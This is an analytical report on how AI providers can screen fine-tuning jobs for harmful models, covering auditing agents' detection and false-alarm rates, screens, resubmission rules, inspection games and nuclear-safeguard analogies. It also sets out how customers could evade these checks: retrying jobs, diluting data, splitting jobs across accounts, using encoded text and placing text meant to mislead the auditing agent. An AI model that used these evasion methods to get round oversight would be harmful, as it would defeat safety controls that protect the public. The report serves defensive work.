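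Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models they had tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI's own checks had stopped none of them. Eight were harmful, and the methods used to make them included jailbreak prompts, encoded text, hidden triggers, a few bad records in an ordinary file, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. The five harmless models were tuned on Alpaca, HelpSteer chat answers, questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

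The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which made 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits that raised an alarm when the threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 0, 1 or 5 per cent.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
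| Reading records only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading records and querying models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus altered benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits combined (reading and querying) | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the agent with the fullest set of tools detected 56.2 per cent, nearly three times as many as the standard benchmark alone. For the last row, another copy of the agent received the conclusions of ten audits, could read their full transcripts and investigated further before giving its own score. This method used only two kinds of tool and raised detection with no false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent.

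Most of Python's apparent improvement in detection, from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent, is probably due to chance in a small sample. At 5 per cent false alarms, the two sets of tools perform almost equally. With 100 harmless audits, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate amounts to a single audit, so one unusually high score can move the threshold. With the fullest set of tools, one harmless audit evidently scored 9. Excluding it means raising the threshold to 10, a score that only 10 of the 160 audits of harmful models reached.

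An audit that reads records and queries the models takes about 24 turns and several minutes, and costs about $1. The average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. This cheap version of the audit detects only 20.3 per cent at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Egler and colleagues say that the version that detects 56.2 per cent costs more, but not how much. Combining ten cheap audits must cost over $10, more than half the price of the $17.42 job that Fraser and colleagues bought from OpenAI.

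### How far to trust the measured rates

One false alarm in 100 independent audits is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. The uncertainty is greater here because the 100 audits cover only five models, and 20 audits of the same model are likely to go wrong in the same way.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding biased behaviour planted in tuned models. In three runs on 48 clean models, each with a different random seed, the method flagged one, two and one of them. It flagged the same model every time. That model had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer, which the base model never did, and the method could not distinguish a harmless new habit from a planted one.

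If audits of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 harmless audits carry about as much information as ten independent ones. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of AI agents' behaviour, accounts for this kind of overlap by resampling whole questions instead of single runs when it calculates error margins. A provider could likewise resample whole models, but five models are too few. Even if the agent had never flagged any of them, about half of all honest datasets could still be of a kind that it regularly flags.

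The 56.2 per cent is also an average over eight harmful models, which real customers are unlikely to produce in equal numbers. The agent did worst on subliminal learning. When it flagged a model there, it was often because of the wording of the prompts rather than the numbers that carried the trait. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold of 9 using the same audits from which they reported the results, so both rates may differ somewhat on new jobs.

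A provider could estimate the false alarm rate much better by auditing 300 different harmless models once each than by auditing five models 60 times each. If 3 of the 300 raised an alarm, the true rate would probably be between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent.

### Agents and screens from 2026

Newer auditing agents have better tools, but their developers have mostly measured how often they detect problems, not how often they raise false alarms. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as excessive flattery, and to deny it. Their agent, which had no access to the training data, made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so an agent that suspected every model would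 score no worse for it.

Some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the agent. It used them too little, failed to separate the useful evidence from the noise, or didn't form a useful hypothesis from what it saw. A provider should therefore retest the whole agent whenever it adds a tool.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, try to make the tuned model describe what it has learned. They trained a small set of added weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached these weights to new models from the same base. On nine models covertly trained with other researchers' methods to answer harmful requests, one of five guesses was right in 57.8 per cent of attempts. This is close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2 per cent, but the two can't be compared because there is no matching false alarm rate. Shenoy and colleagues say that false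 alarms are common. The method takes a lot of compute to set up but little to apply, so it may be more useful for suggesting what an agent should test than for raising alarms.

An agent can also get ideas from *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the probabilities that the base and tuned models assign to each possible next word. This comparison can reveal a change even on text unrelated to the new behaviour.

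*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a screen that takes little compute and needs neither prompts nor the customer's training data. The provider first trains reference models on harmful answers, refusals and ordinary tasks. It then measures whether a customer's job changed the weights more in the direction of the harmful references or of the others. Four to eight reference runs of each type were enough. In four kinds of test, a harmful model scored higher than a harmless one 91 to 100 per cent of the time.

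TRACE looks promising as a first screen, but it is unclear how well it would work on a file like SafeOff, in which every record is clean. The harmful models used to test TRACE were trained on openly harmful answers, many of which a content filter should catch.

An earlier screen did much worse when other researchers tested it, which is a reason for caution. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the internal activity of the base model and the tuned model on a few prompts. In tests on a model with half a billion weights, it separated harmful jobs from clean ones perfectly when only 1 per cent of the records were bad. When Bao and colleagues tried it on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the harmful model scored higher than the clean one only 66 to 73 per cent of the time. These results may understate its accuracy, because Bao and colleagues had to adapt it and were testing it against their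 own method, but a provider would also have to adapt it.

Screens that target a single type of misuse can be more accurate. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports over 99 per cent accuracy for detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify encoded text. A provider could run several such detectors, but each one adds false alarms, as each extra category does in an acceptance test.

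### How many alarms are true

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when bad jobs are rare. If π is the share of jobs that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a provider audits 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are bad. At Egler and colleagues' rates, the agent catches 56.2 per cent of bad jobs and flags 1 per cent of honest customers' jobs. It would catch about 6 bad jobs and flag about 100 honest ones, so about 5 per cent of its alarms would be true. If 100 of the jobs were bad, it would catch 56 of them and flag 99 honest ones, and 36 per cent of its alarms would be true. No provider appears to have published how many of its jobs are bad, so either case could be realistic.

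Uncertainty about the false alarm rate matters as much. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are bad, about 65 per cent of alarms would be correct at a false alarm rate of 0.03 per cent, but only 1 per cent would be correct at a rate of 5.4 per cent. A provider that relied on the published figure could plan for 100 complaints and get 540.

When only about 5 per cent of flagged jobs are bad, automatic rejection makes sense only if missing a bad job does at least 18 times as much damage as turning away an honest customer. That ratio is plausible for jobs that train a model to help with biological weapons, but doubtful for jobs that train it to use rude language. A better option is to have a person review each flagged job. If each review takes three hours (an invented figure), the 106 alarms per 10,000 jobs would take one reviewer about two months.

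Running a screen that takes little compute first, and having the agent audit only the jobs it flags, can reduce false alarms further. For example, a screen that flags 80 per cent of bad jobs and 5 per cent of honest ones would leave the agent about 510 jobs to audit instead of 10,000. The table shows the results for the 10 bad jobs and 9,990 honest ones under different assumptions.

| Inspection | Bad jobs caught | Honest customers flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
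|---|---|---|---|
| Agent audits every job | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| Screen, then agent, with independent errors | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| Screen, then agent, when the same honest customers set off both | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |

If the errors are independent, the screen cuts the number of wrongly flagged customers from 100 to 5 and misses only about one more bad job. In the worst case, it reduces the number of audits but prevents no false alarms.

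The truth is probably somewhere in between. A pharmacy's questions about doses can raise a score based on how often the base model refuses the prompts, and can also lead an agent that reads the file to flag it. A bad job has to set off both the screen and the agent to be caught, so together they could catch as many as 5.6 of the 10 if they are good at detecting the same kinds, or as few as 3.6 if they are good at detecting different kinds.

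*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on records of AI agents at work rather than on fine-tuning jobs. A lightweight gate determines when to run a more compute-intensive language-model audit. Tuning the instructions for both together cut the number of audits by 48 per cent and raised detection from 31.7 to 78.0 per cent on validation data. On new tasks, the system detected 72.8 per cent of bad runs with 5.9 per cent false alarms. A provider needs rates like these, measured on the whole system, because multiplying the error rates of separately tested stages gives the right answer only if the stages' errors are independent.

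A provider can check whether the agent's false alarms depend on the screen's by also auditing a random sample of the jobs that passed the screen. If the errors are independent, the agent should flag about 1 per cent of the honest jobs in both groups. In the worst case in the table, it would flag 20 per cent of the honest jobs that the screen flagged and none of those that passed. The sample is a poor way to measure missed bad jobs, because only 2 of the roughly 9,490 jobs that passed are bad. To measure misses, the provider has to add test jobs that it knows are harmful.

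The agent's knowledge of earlier results can also create dependence. According to *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), language models that check solutions to reasoning problems become more reluctant to report errors when they see a history of audits and repairs. It isn't clear that an agent auditing fine-tuning jobs would react the same way. The provider could withhold the screen's score from the agent, or compare audits with and without the score. The comparison should include both harmful and harmless jobs, because a drop in false alarms may only mean that the agent flags fewer jobs of both kinds.

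### When an honest dataset weakens safety

These calculations divide jobs into good and bad, but a customer with good intentions can produce an unsafe model. Egler and colleagues counted their Alpaca model as harmless. In one audit, the agent sent it a lightly encoded request for ways to destroy property. The base model decoded the request and refused, while the tuned model gave a list. An alarm about this model is false if the agent is meant to find malicious customers, but true if it is meant to find weakened models.

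Egler and colleagues say that a provider should avoid disrupting legitimate customers except where their fine-tuning does unintended harm. But they count every alarm about the Alpaca model as false, so some of the agent's apparent errors may be alarms a provider would want.

Other alarms were less justified. The agent gave high scores to the model trained on proteins and disease because it mistook the data for medical misinformation. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse, but its answers were incoherent and not very helpful. A skilled auditor can get harmful answers out of almost any model if it tries long enough, so a harmful answer is evidence against a customer's data only if the base model refuses under the same pressure.

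The written reports can contain the same mistake. In one audit, the tuned model answered 4.33 per cent of the benchmark's harmful requests and the base model answered 5.33 per cent, but the agent still gave the tuned model a score of 6. This was the subliminal learning model, which was trained on data from a misaligned teacher, so the agent was right to suspect it. But most of the evidence in the report would have applied equally to the base model.

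A provider can avoid some of the confusion by deciding separately whether to release the tuned model and whether to restrict the customer's account. The first decision depends on how the model behaves, whatever the customer intended, and the second depends on evidence of intent, such as encoded harmful text in the file or repeated attempts to hide it. The provider might reasonably require the Alpaca customer to fix the model but should not treat them with suspicion.

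Separate decisions also need separate base rates. Malicious customers may be one in a thousand or fewer. Jobs that noticeably weaken refusals could be far more common, since many ordinary datasets have done so in experiments. If 95 per cent of an agent's alarms concern honest customers, it looks poor at finding malice but could still be quite good at finding weakened models.

Some customers want this kind of alarm. In a forum post, *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, a developer described checking every training prompt with OpenAI's moderation tool, but the tuned model still occasionally produced violent or discriminatory text. The developer was already filtering the model's answers and worried about losing the account. A provider that reported the problem before release would have helped this customer.

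### What a wrong rejection costs

The customer's direct loss from a false alarm is the training fee. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer complained that OpenAI had blocked a model that cost $500 to fine-tune, citing harassment. The data taught the model a small programming language and, by the customer's account, contained nothing negative. Earlier false alarms had cost the customer only about $5 each and hadn't seemed worth pursuing.

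Refunding customers for false alarms would cost the provider little. If 1 per cent of honest customers get a false alarm and their jobs cost the same as everyone else's, the refunds would take about 1 per cent of training revenue. Microsoft already waives the charge when a job fails its checks.

A refund doesn't make up for the time spent preparing data or the damage done to the data in trying to pass a filter. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a customer had used OpenAI's moderation tool to clean conversations, but Microsoft's check still rejected them. Some uses depend on the flagged records. Ayala wrote that the 70 or so lines Microsoft flagged as violent were essential to a classifier, which presumably has to be trained on violent text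 to recognise it.

These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, and outsiders can't inspect their data, so the posts don't show how often providers reject legitimate jobs. Most concern the check on the training file, not an investigation of the finished model. They show that customers find it hardest to accept being unable to learn the reason for a rejection or reach someone who can change it. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that they too wished they could tell harmful datasets from harmless ones more precisely.

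Wrongly rejecting a job can also make customers less safe, because a company that can't get its model approved may fine-tune an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider tests the result.

### Responses short of refusal

A provider can respond to a flagged job without rejecting it. If it has milder responses that cause honest customers little trouble, it can set a more sensitive threshold and catch more bad jobs.

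When a provider explains a flag to a customer, naming a harm category or line number is useful if particular records broke a rule, but aggregate harm can't be traced to particular records. In that case, the provider can report the kind of request on which the tuned model got worse, with the base model's rate for comparison, and describe any pattern in the data. An agent's report is a good starting point, but a person should check that its evidence distinguishes the tuned model from the base model. The explanation should leave out the exact test prompts.

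Many weakened models can be repaired with a little more training. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 to 50 examples, and Zhang and colleagues found that models tuned on harmless data still recognise harmful requests and have mainly become more compliant. *DataRx* (2026) proposes testing the customer's model before choosing safety examples. Examples built on requests the model already refuses would mostly be redundant, so the method looks for requests it answers. This is easy for a provider because the failed safety test has already produced a list of them. The provider then has to retest the model on different requests, because a model that had only memorised the corrections could pass the original test.

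The provider could also remove the records that do the most damage. Reddy and colleagues report that their filtered version of Tulu 3 largely preserved the model's abilities and sometimes improved them. But a customer with a small specialised dataset may not be able to spare a fifth of it.

A newer option is to patch the model without retraining it. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extract a direction associated with safe behaviour from the original model and add it to the tuned model as a small set of removable weights. They tested the patch on public variants of two models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The Llama variants had lost an average of 4.9 points on safety, and the patch raised their safety scores by 8.5 points with little change in needless refusals or general ability. The patch recovered about 55 per cent of the loss averaged over safety, cyber misuse, needless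 refusals and general ability.

On the Qwen variants it recovered about 36 per cent, and gains in safety more often reduced usefulness. These models had not become less safe on average. Their main problem was too many refusals, which a safety patch can make worse. A pharmacy that paid for fine-tuning because the base model refused its questions would want to test the patched model before accepting it.

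The provider can restrict deployment by releasing a model for a narrower use than the customer asked for. A model that sorts complaints needs to output only a few labels, and software can block everything else, so it hardly matters whether the model would explain how to make a bomb. For a chat assistant, the provider could require a stricter content filter, limit access to the customer's own staff or monitor traffic for the first few weeks. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a graded response to risky GPT-5 requests. An organisation that repeatedly sends them gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. A provider could give a flagged fine-tuning customer a similar period to explain or repair a model, but it should keep the model offline during that period if the suspected harm is severe.

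In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer who wanted to build a therapy assistant could find no way to contest OpenAI's rejection of their data. Appeals are useful because they give the provider information it lacks, above all what the model is for. According to the reply about image models, OpenAI has a trust tier in which it reviews partners' use cases. Reviewing the use before training would spare regular customers in sensitive fields from appealing every time.

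Rerunning the same audit is a poor substitute for an appeal. It helps if a stray answer or an unlucky choice of prompts caused the alarm, as may have happened to the user whose GPT-4.1 mini model failed after an identical job had passed. But it won't help a customer like the one with the habit of writing "record", because the same harmless feature will set off the detector again. A reviewer needs different evidence, such as answers from the base model under the same conditions or the customer's own account of the data.

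The provider should record how each case ends, because reviewed alarms are the best source of data on its false alarm rate. Appeals alone aren't reliable enough, since a customer who lost $5 may not bother to appeal and a malicious customer with a good story may win. Reviewing a random sample of uncontested rejections would partly correct for this.

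## Customers who adapt to the inspection

A customer who wants a harmful model can learn how the provider tests fine-tuning jobs and change the job so that it passes. Acceptance plans and control charts were not designed for this, because they assume that a product's defects do not depend on how the inspector looks for them. A factory, for example, makes the same bad fuses whether the inspector tests 50 or 500.

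The foreword to the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), better known as MIL-STD-105E, assumes that sampling is based on chance events in lots "produced in a stable environment". NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* adds that the buyer and producer both expect the lots to typically be as good as the buyer specified.

### Careless and deliberate customers

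The assumption roughly holds for a careless customer. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its old contracts chooses them for business reasons, and any loss of refusals is a side effect it doesn't know about. Its model would have the same harmful-answer rate whether the provider ran 100 test prompts or 1,000, so the calculated error rates apply.

Honest customers do react to rejections. The customer who cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 did so to get it past OpenAI's filter. Someone who tries several versions and keeps the first that passes has chosen it partly by luck, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

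With a deliberate customer, the calculated error rates can be badly wrong. Evasion can affect the statistics in several ways.

| Form of evasion | Effect on the statistics | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour outside the tested prompts | The measured rate stays near the base model's | Prompts based on the training file, monitoring in use |
| Harm spread over jobs or accounts | Each result stays within its limits | Linking accounts, comparing with the original base model |
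| Dilution with ordinary records | The file's average score looks more normal | Counting suspicious records, testing the tuned model |
| Repeated submission | Each try is another chance to pass | Stricter tests for later tries |

A larger test does not help if the harmful behaviour lies outside the kind of prompts tested. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of the kind of prompts in the test and to most prompts of another kind. The plan (100, 4) rejects it 5.1 per cent of the time, exactly as often as it rejects a model that gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of every kind of prompt.

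Spreading jobs over several accounts leaves each control chart with less data. A CUSUM chart takes about ten jobs to signal a shift of one standard deviation, but if the customer runs each job from a separate account, every chart has only one point.

Diluting damaging records with ordinary ones mainly weakens scores averaged over the training file. If a customer adds two ordinary records for every damaging one, the average shifts only a third as far, and the provider needs nine times as many records to detect the shift, even if all honest customers are alike. Testing the tuned model is more robust because it measures the damage that remains after dilution. Wang and colleagues' most diluted SafeOff mixtures still did a great deal of damage.

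### Repeated submission

The plan (100, 4) accepts a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 8 per cent only 9 per cent of the time. But if the customer submits the job ten times and the results are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is

1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ = 0.61

The customer needs only the money for ten jobs, and no skill or knowledge of the test. If the provider reused the same prompts, the test results would be less independent of each other, but a customer could then gradually adapt the data to those prompts.

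The table compares some possible rules, taking an acceptable model to have a true rate of 2 per cent and a bad one 8 per cent.

| Rule | Bad model passes at least once | Acceptable model rejected, per try |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 4), ten tries | 61% | 5.1% |
| (100, 4), three tries at most | 25% | 5.1% |
| (100, 2), ten tries | 11% | 32% |
| (100, 4), then (300, 12) for up to nine more tries | 12% | 5.1%, then 0.8% |

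A limit of three tries would stop few honest customers with acceptable models, since three false alarms in a row are very unlikely. But it would also stop an honest customer who needs a fourth attempt to repair a damaged model. Lowering the cut-off to 2 is worse, because it rejects almost a third of acceptable models. The larger test for resubmissions looks like the best of these rules, because an honest customer waits only a little longer for the result and is less likely to get a second false alarm.

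The provider could also add up the results of all the tries, but this is unfair to a customer who has fixed the problem. Suppose the original model gave 8 harmful answers in 100 and the repaired one gives 2 in 100. The total of 10 in 200 is over 7, a suitable cut-off for a test of that size, even though the new model is fine. Pooling results therefore makes sense only while the dataset is substantially the same. Otherwise, the provider should test the new model afresh.

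Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), a supplier may resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining every unit and removing or correcting the defective ones. Another US military specification, *MIL-DTL-642E*, requires stricter inspection of resubmitted lots and disclosure of the earlier rejection. A fine-tuning provider can also inspect resubmitted datasets more strictly, but when the harm comes from many examples in combination, there may be no defective record to remove. The provider could instead require a change to the data or added safety training before the customer resubmits.

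Secret prompts that change from job to job make it harder to adapt a dataset to the test. Some sets of prompts will be harder than others, so the provider should also give each new set to the base model and compare the results. The main drawback is that honest customers can't reproduce a failed test or see exactly what went wrong. The provider can reduce this problem by showing them similar prompts that it doesn't use in the test.

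### Switching rules

MIL-STD-105 makes inspection stricter or looser according to the supplier's record. The US military cancelled the standard in 1995, but civilian versions continue to use its tables. The 1989 edition starts every supplier on normal inspection and has these rules:

- Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive lots lead to tightened inspection, which has a stricter plan.
- Five acceptances in a row restore normal inspection.
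- Ten acceptances in a row allow reduced inspection, with smaller samples, if the samples contained few defective items and production is steady.
- One rejection, or irregular production, ends reduced inspection.
- Five rejections under tightened inspection suspend the procedure until the supplier corrects the cause.

These rules save work when a supplier's past lots are a good guide to the next one. A patient customer can exploit them by submitting ten harmless jobs and then a harmful one. At the price Fraser and colleagues paid for tuning GPT-4o-mini, the ten jobs would cost about $174.

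Suppose, for illustration, that the provider's reduced plan is (40, 2). It rejects 4.6 per cent of models with a true rate of 2 per cent, about the same as the normal plan, (100, 4), so honest customers would notice only a difference in speed. But it accepts 37 per cent of models with a true rate of 8 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under the normal plan. A provider that checked only its false alarm rate would miss this loss of protection.

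The safest change is to keep the full test for every job and let a good record reduce only the frequency of longer audits, never to zero. A new kind of dataset should count as irregular production and end any reduction. The standard also excludes resubmitted lots from its switching rules, which is worth copying because a customer could otherwise build a good record from lucky retries. The drawback is that honest customers still undergo full tests after years of clean jobs. The provider could compensate them in ways that don't weaken inspection, such as faster appeals.

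### A small inspection game

Game theory can help decide how often to inspect when the people being inspected respond to that frequency. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) opens with the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors check nobody, passengers have no reason to pay. If they check everyone, all passengers pay and the inspectors collect no fines. The solution is to check a random share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 (invented figures), that is one passenger in 20, and dodging the fare then costs as much on average as paying it.

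The table shows a similar game for fine-tuning, with invented payoffs. The provider loses 1 unit by running an audit, which catches a harmful job half the time. If a harmful job isn't caught, the provider loses 100 and the customer gains 10. A customer who is caught loses 20. Each cell gives the provider's average payoff and then the customer's, relative to an honest job with no audit.

| | Honest job | Harmful job |
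|---|---|---|
| Audit | −1, 0 | −51, −5 |
| No audit | 0, 0 | −100, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the provider always audits, the customer stays honest, and the provider could then save money by not auditing. If it never audits, the customer submits harmful jobs, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. In the mixed equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

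If p is the share of jobs the provider audits, a harmful job earns the customer nothing on average when

10(1 − p) − 5p = 0

which gives p = 2/3. If h is the share of harmful jobs, auditing and not auditing cost the provider the same when

1 + 50h = 100h

which gives h = 2 per cent. The provider loses an average of 2 units per job.

The provider can do better by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it. At a rate of 70 per cent, a harmful job earns the customer −0.5 on average, so a customer who cares only about these payoffs stays honest, and the provider loses only 0.7 units per job. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. In one of Avenhaus's models, where inspections can cause false alarms, some violations always remain in equilibrium unless the inspector commits to a strategy in advance. A provider therefore has a reason to publish how often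 it audits, as long as it keeps secret which jobs it will audit.

The provider needs to pick jobs for audit at random. Suppose it audits two jobs out of every three in a fixed pattern. A customer who works out the pattern submits the harmful job in the unaudited position and earns 10 every time. If the provider audits the same number of jobs at random, a harmful job earns nothing on average, wherever the customer puts it. A known monthly quota has a similar weakness, because a customer who can count the audits can wait until the provider has used them up.

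Real inspections are often less random than they look. Munich's ticket inspectors recovered only about half their cost in fines, according to a 1997 newspaper report. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. He also finds that violators do worse when they cannot observe inspections. A fine-tuning customer might recognise an audit by the delay it causes, so the provider could hold every model for the same length of time, though every customer would then have a short wait.

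Frequent audits can't make up for a very low detection rate. In this example, an audit that catches less than a third of harmful jobs will not deter the customer even if the provider audits every job. Egler and colleagues' cheap audit, which detects about 20 per cent, would therefore not deter the customer, but their fullest version would. A heavier penalty would let the provider audit fewer jobs. If a caught customer lost 50 instead of 20, the provider would need to audit only a third of them.

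The game leaves out the many customers who would never submit a harmful job. If only one job in 1,000 is harmful and an audit catches a harmful job half the time, auditing a job is worthwhile only when a harmful job does at least 2,000 times as much damage as the audit costs. The provider should therefore concentrate audits where harm would be greatest, such as on its most capable models. Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into areas where violations are more profitable.

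### Nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors have to detect an opponent who may take a little material at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. For each part of a plant, the inspectors calculate a material balance over some period:

beginning inventory + transfers in − transfers out − ending inventory

Because mass is conserved, the true balance is zero if nothing is missing. Measurement errors give the measured balance a standard deviation of σ. An annual test with an alarm limit of 1.65σ has a 5 per cent false alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 3.3σ.

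That may still be a large amount of plutonium. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with a σ of 0.3 per cent, or 24 kilograms. The annual balance would reliably reveal only losses of about 79 kilograms or more (the paper gives 92, but 3.3 × 24 is 79). The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms, so large plants need other safeguards too.

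A thief can also lower the chance of detection by spreading the theft over two years. If half of a 3.3σ loss falls in each year, each annual test has a 50 per cent chance of missing its half. The chance that both tests miss is 25 per cent, so the chance of detection drops from 95 to 75 per cent. Burr and colleagues compared the annual test with a CUSUM, which has no fixed decision date.

| Loss | Detected by annual test | Detected by CUSUM |
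|---|---|---|
| 3.3σ in a single balance period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65σ in a single balance period | 50% | 96% |
| 3.3σ spread evenly over months 7 to 18 | 75% | 79% |

The CUSUM is much better at detecting a small sudden loss but only slightly better when the thief spreads the loss over two years. Using both tests, with the limits adjusted to keep the false alarm rate at 5 per cent a year, raised detection of the spread-out loss to 88 per cent.

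No single test is best for every pattern of theft. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* notes that a test cannot be both as sensitive and as quick as possible. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, suggest running two CUSUMs together, one tuned to sudden losses and one to slow losses. A provider could do the same with a customer's successive jobs, so that neither one big change nor a series of small ones would easily escape detection.

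A provider could also divide its checks as the IAEA does, by running its standard test on every job and a full audit on some jobs chosen at random. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), IAEA inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large diversions from a few of them, and more sensitive measurements of a random sample to find small diversions from many containers.

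IAEA inspectors remeasure a sample of the items a nuclear plant declares, because the operator might falsify the records to hide a theft. A provider should likewise check a customer's description of a dataset. It is better placed to do this than the IAEA, because it holds the whole dataset and the model from before and after fine-tuning.

Unlike plutonium, a model's behaviour is not conserved. Plutonium that leaves a plant creates a shortage, and a thief needs several kilograms of it, so small thefts add up to a total that inspectors know to look for. A tuned model can become more harmful on one subject without changing on any other, so a normal result on the tested prompts puts no limit on how harmful the model is on other prompts. A customer also doesn't have to accumulate anything, since one harmful model may be enough.

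In nuclear inspection, the accounts cover only what a state declares. Burr and colleagues describe how the discovery of an undeclared facility in the early 1990s led the IAEA to look for undeclared activity across whole countries. A fine-tuning provider will similarly miss behaviour that its prompts don't cover, even if it uses the sequential tests.

### How tested defences hold up

There is little evidence on how well defences work against customers who know about them. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditing agent and failed, but they give no figures for these attempts. They think a sophisticated attacker might succeed, either with data the agent can't interpret or with text in the file that misleads it. The agent reads material written by the customer it is investigating, so a provider should assume that some of it is meant to influence the agent.

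They also caution that attackers can still often evade the agent, because its detection rate is a little over 50 per cent. A customer who knows the agent's weaknesses would choose the kind of job it detects least often, so the lowest detection rate matters more than the average.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* presents a more detailed test of encoded text, a benchmark for defences against customers who teach a model to read and write harmful content in code. Youstra and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-70B on harmless and harmful datasets, then checked whether several monitors could detect harmful requests while the tuned models were in use. Their own monitor is a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity at the end of a request. They trained it on activity from several tuned models so that it would not depend on the details of one job.

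The table shows the share of encoded harmful requests that each monitor detected, for codes that the probe had not seen in training.

| Monitor | New letter-substitution code | New code disguised as ordinary English | Code from a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet, told to watch for codes | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| The tuned model, checking its own input | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
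| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe was the only monitor that did well on all three. Claude Sonnet did better than the probe on two of them, but it detected only 45.8 per cent on another disguised code, which the probe had seen in training. The moderation tool was useless because it classifies the visible text.

The "new family" is a fairly mild test, since that code replaces letters by a fixed rule, as some of the training codes do. When trained only on plain text, the probe had limited success with unfamiliar codes, and adding a single family of codes to its training improved it dramatically. A customer who invents a quite different code might therefore evade the probe more often than these figures suggest.

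The researchers did not test the probe against anyone trying to defeat it. They found about 100 independent directions in the model's activity that each identified harmful requests almost perfectly. A provider might use several probes based on different directions and keep them secret, so that defeating one would not defeat them all. The researchers did not test this either, and one change to the model might affect many directions at once.

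### Customer verification and monitoring in use

A limit on resubmissions does not work if a rejected customer can open another account. A customer with three tries on each of ten accounts would get a bad model past the plan (100, 4) at least once 94 per cent of the time. Providers therefore need a way to recognise a returning customer, such as checking a company's registration, its payment details and the identity of the person responsible for the account.

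Verification also strengthens deterrence. A customer who can start again under a new name loses only the training fee when caught, while a verified company may lose access permanently. In the inspection game, a larger loss for customers who were caught halved the number of audits the provider needed. But verification doesn't show what a customer intends, and an attacker may use a stolen identity or a genuine company's account.

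Asking for documents takes honest customers' time and reduces their privacy. Students, independent researchers and very small firms may not have the documents that a large company can produce in minutes. A provider could ask for little when a customer tunes a small model and more when the model is highly capable, so that the burden is roughly proportional to the possible harm.

Monitoring the model in use can catch behaviour that the provider's test prompts missed. The customer eventually has to trigger a hidden behaviour to benefit from it, and the provider can then examine the actual request and answer. Each further harmful request gives the monitor another chance to detect the behaviour. A monitor that misses 3.2 per cent of harmful requests, as the probe did with the new letter-substitution code, would miss three in a row only about once in 30,000 times if its errors were independent.

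Repeated checks also produce false alarms. For models tuned on harmless data, the probe made errors on up to 0.4 per cent of prompts. If all of these errors were false alarms, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests a month could have up to 40 of them flagged. A provider should therefore respond to an unusual rate of flagged requests, and save immediate action for the most dangerous requests.

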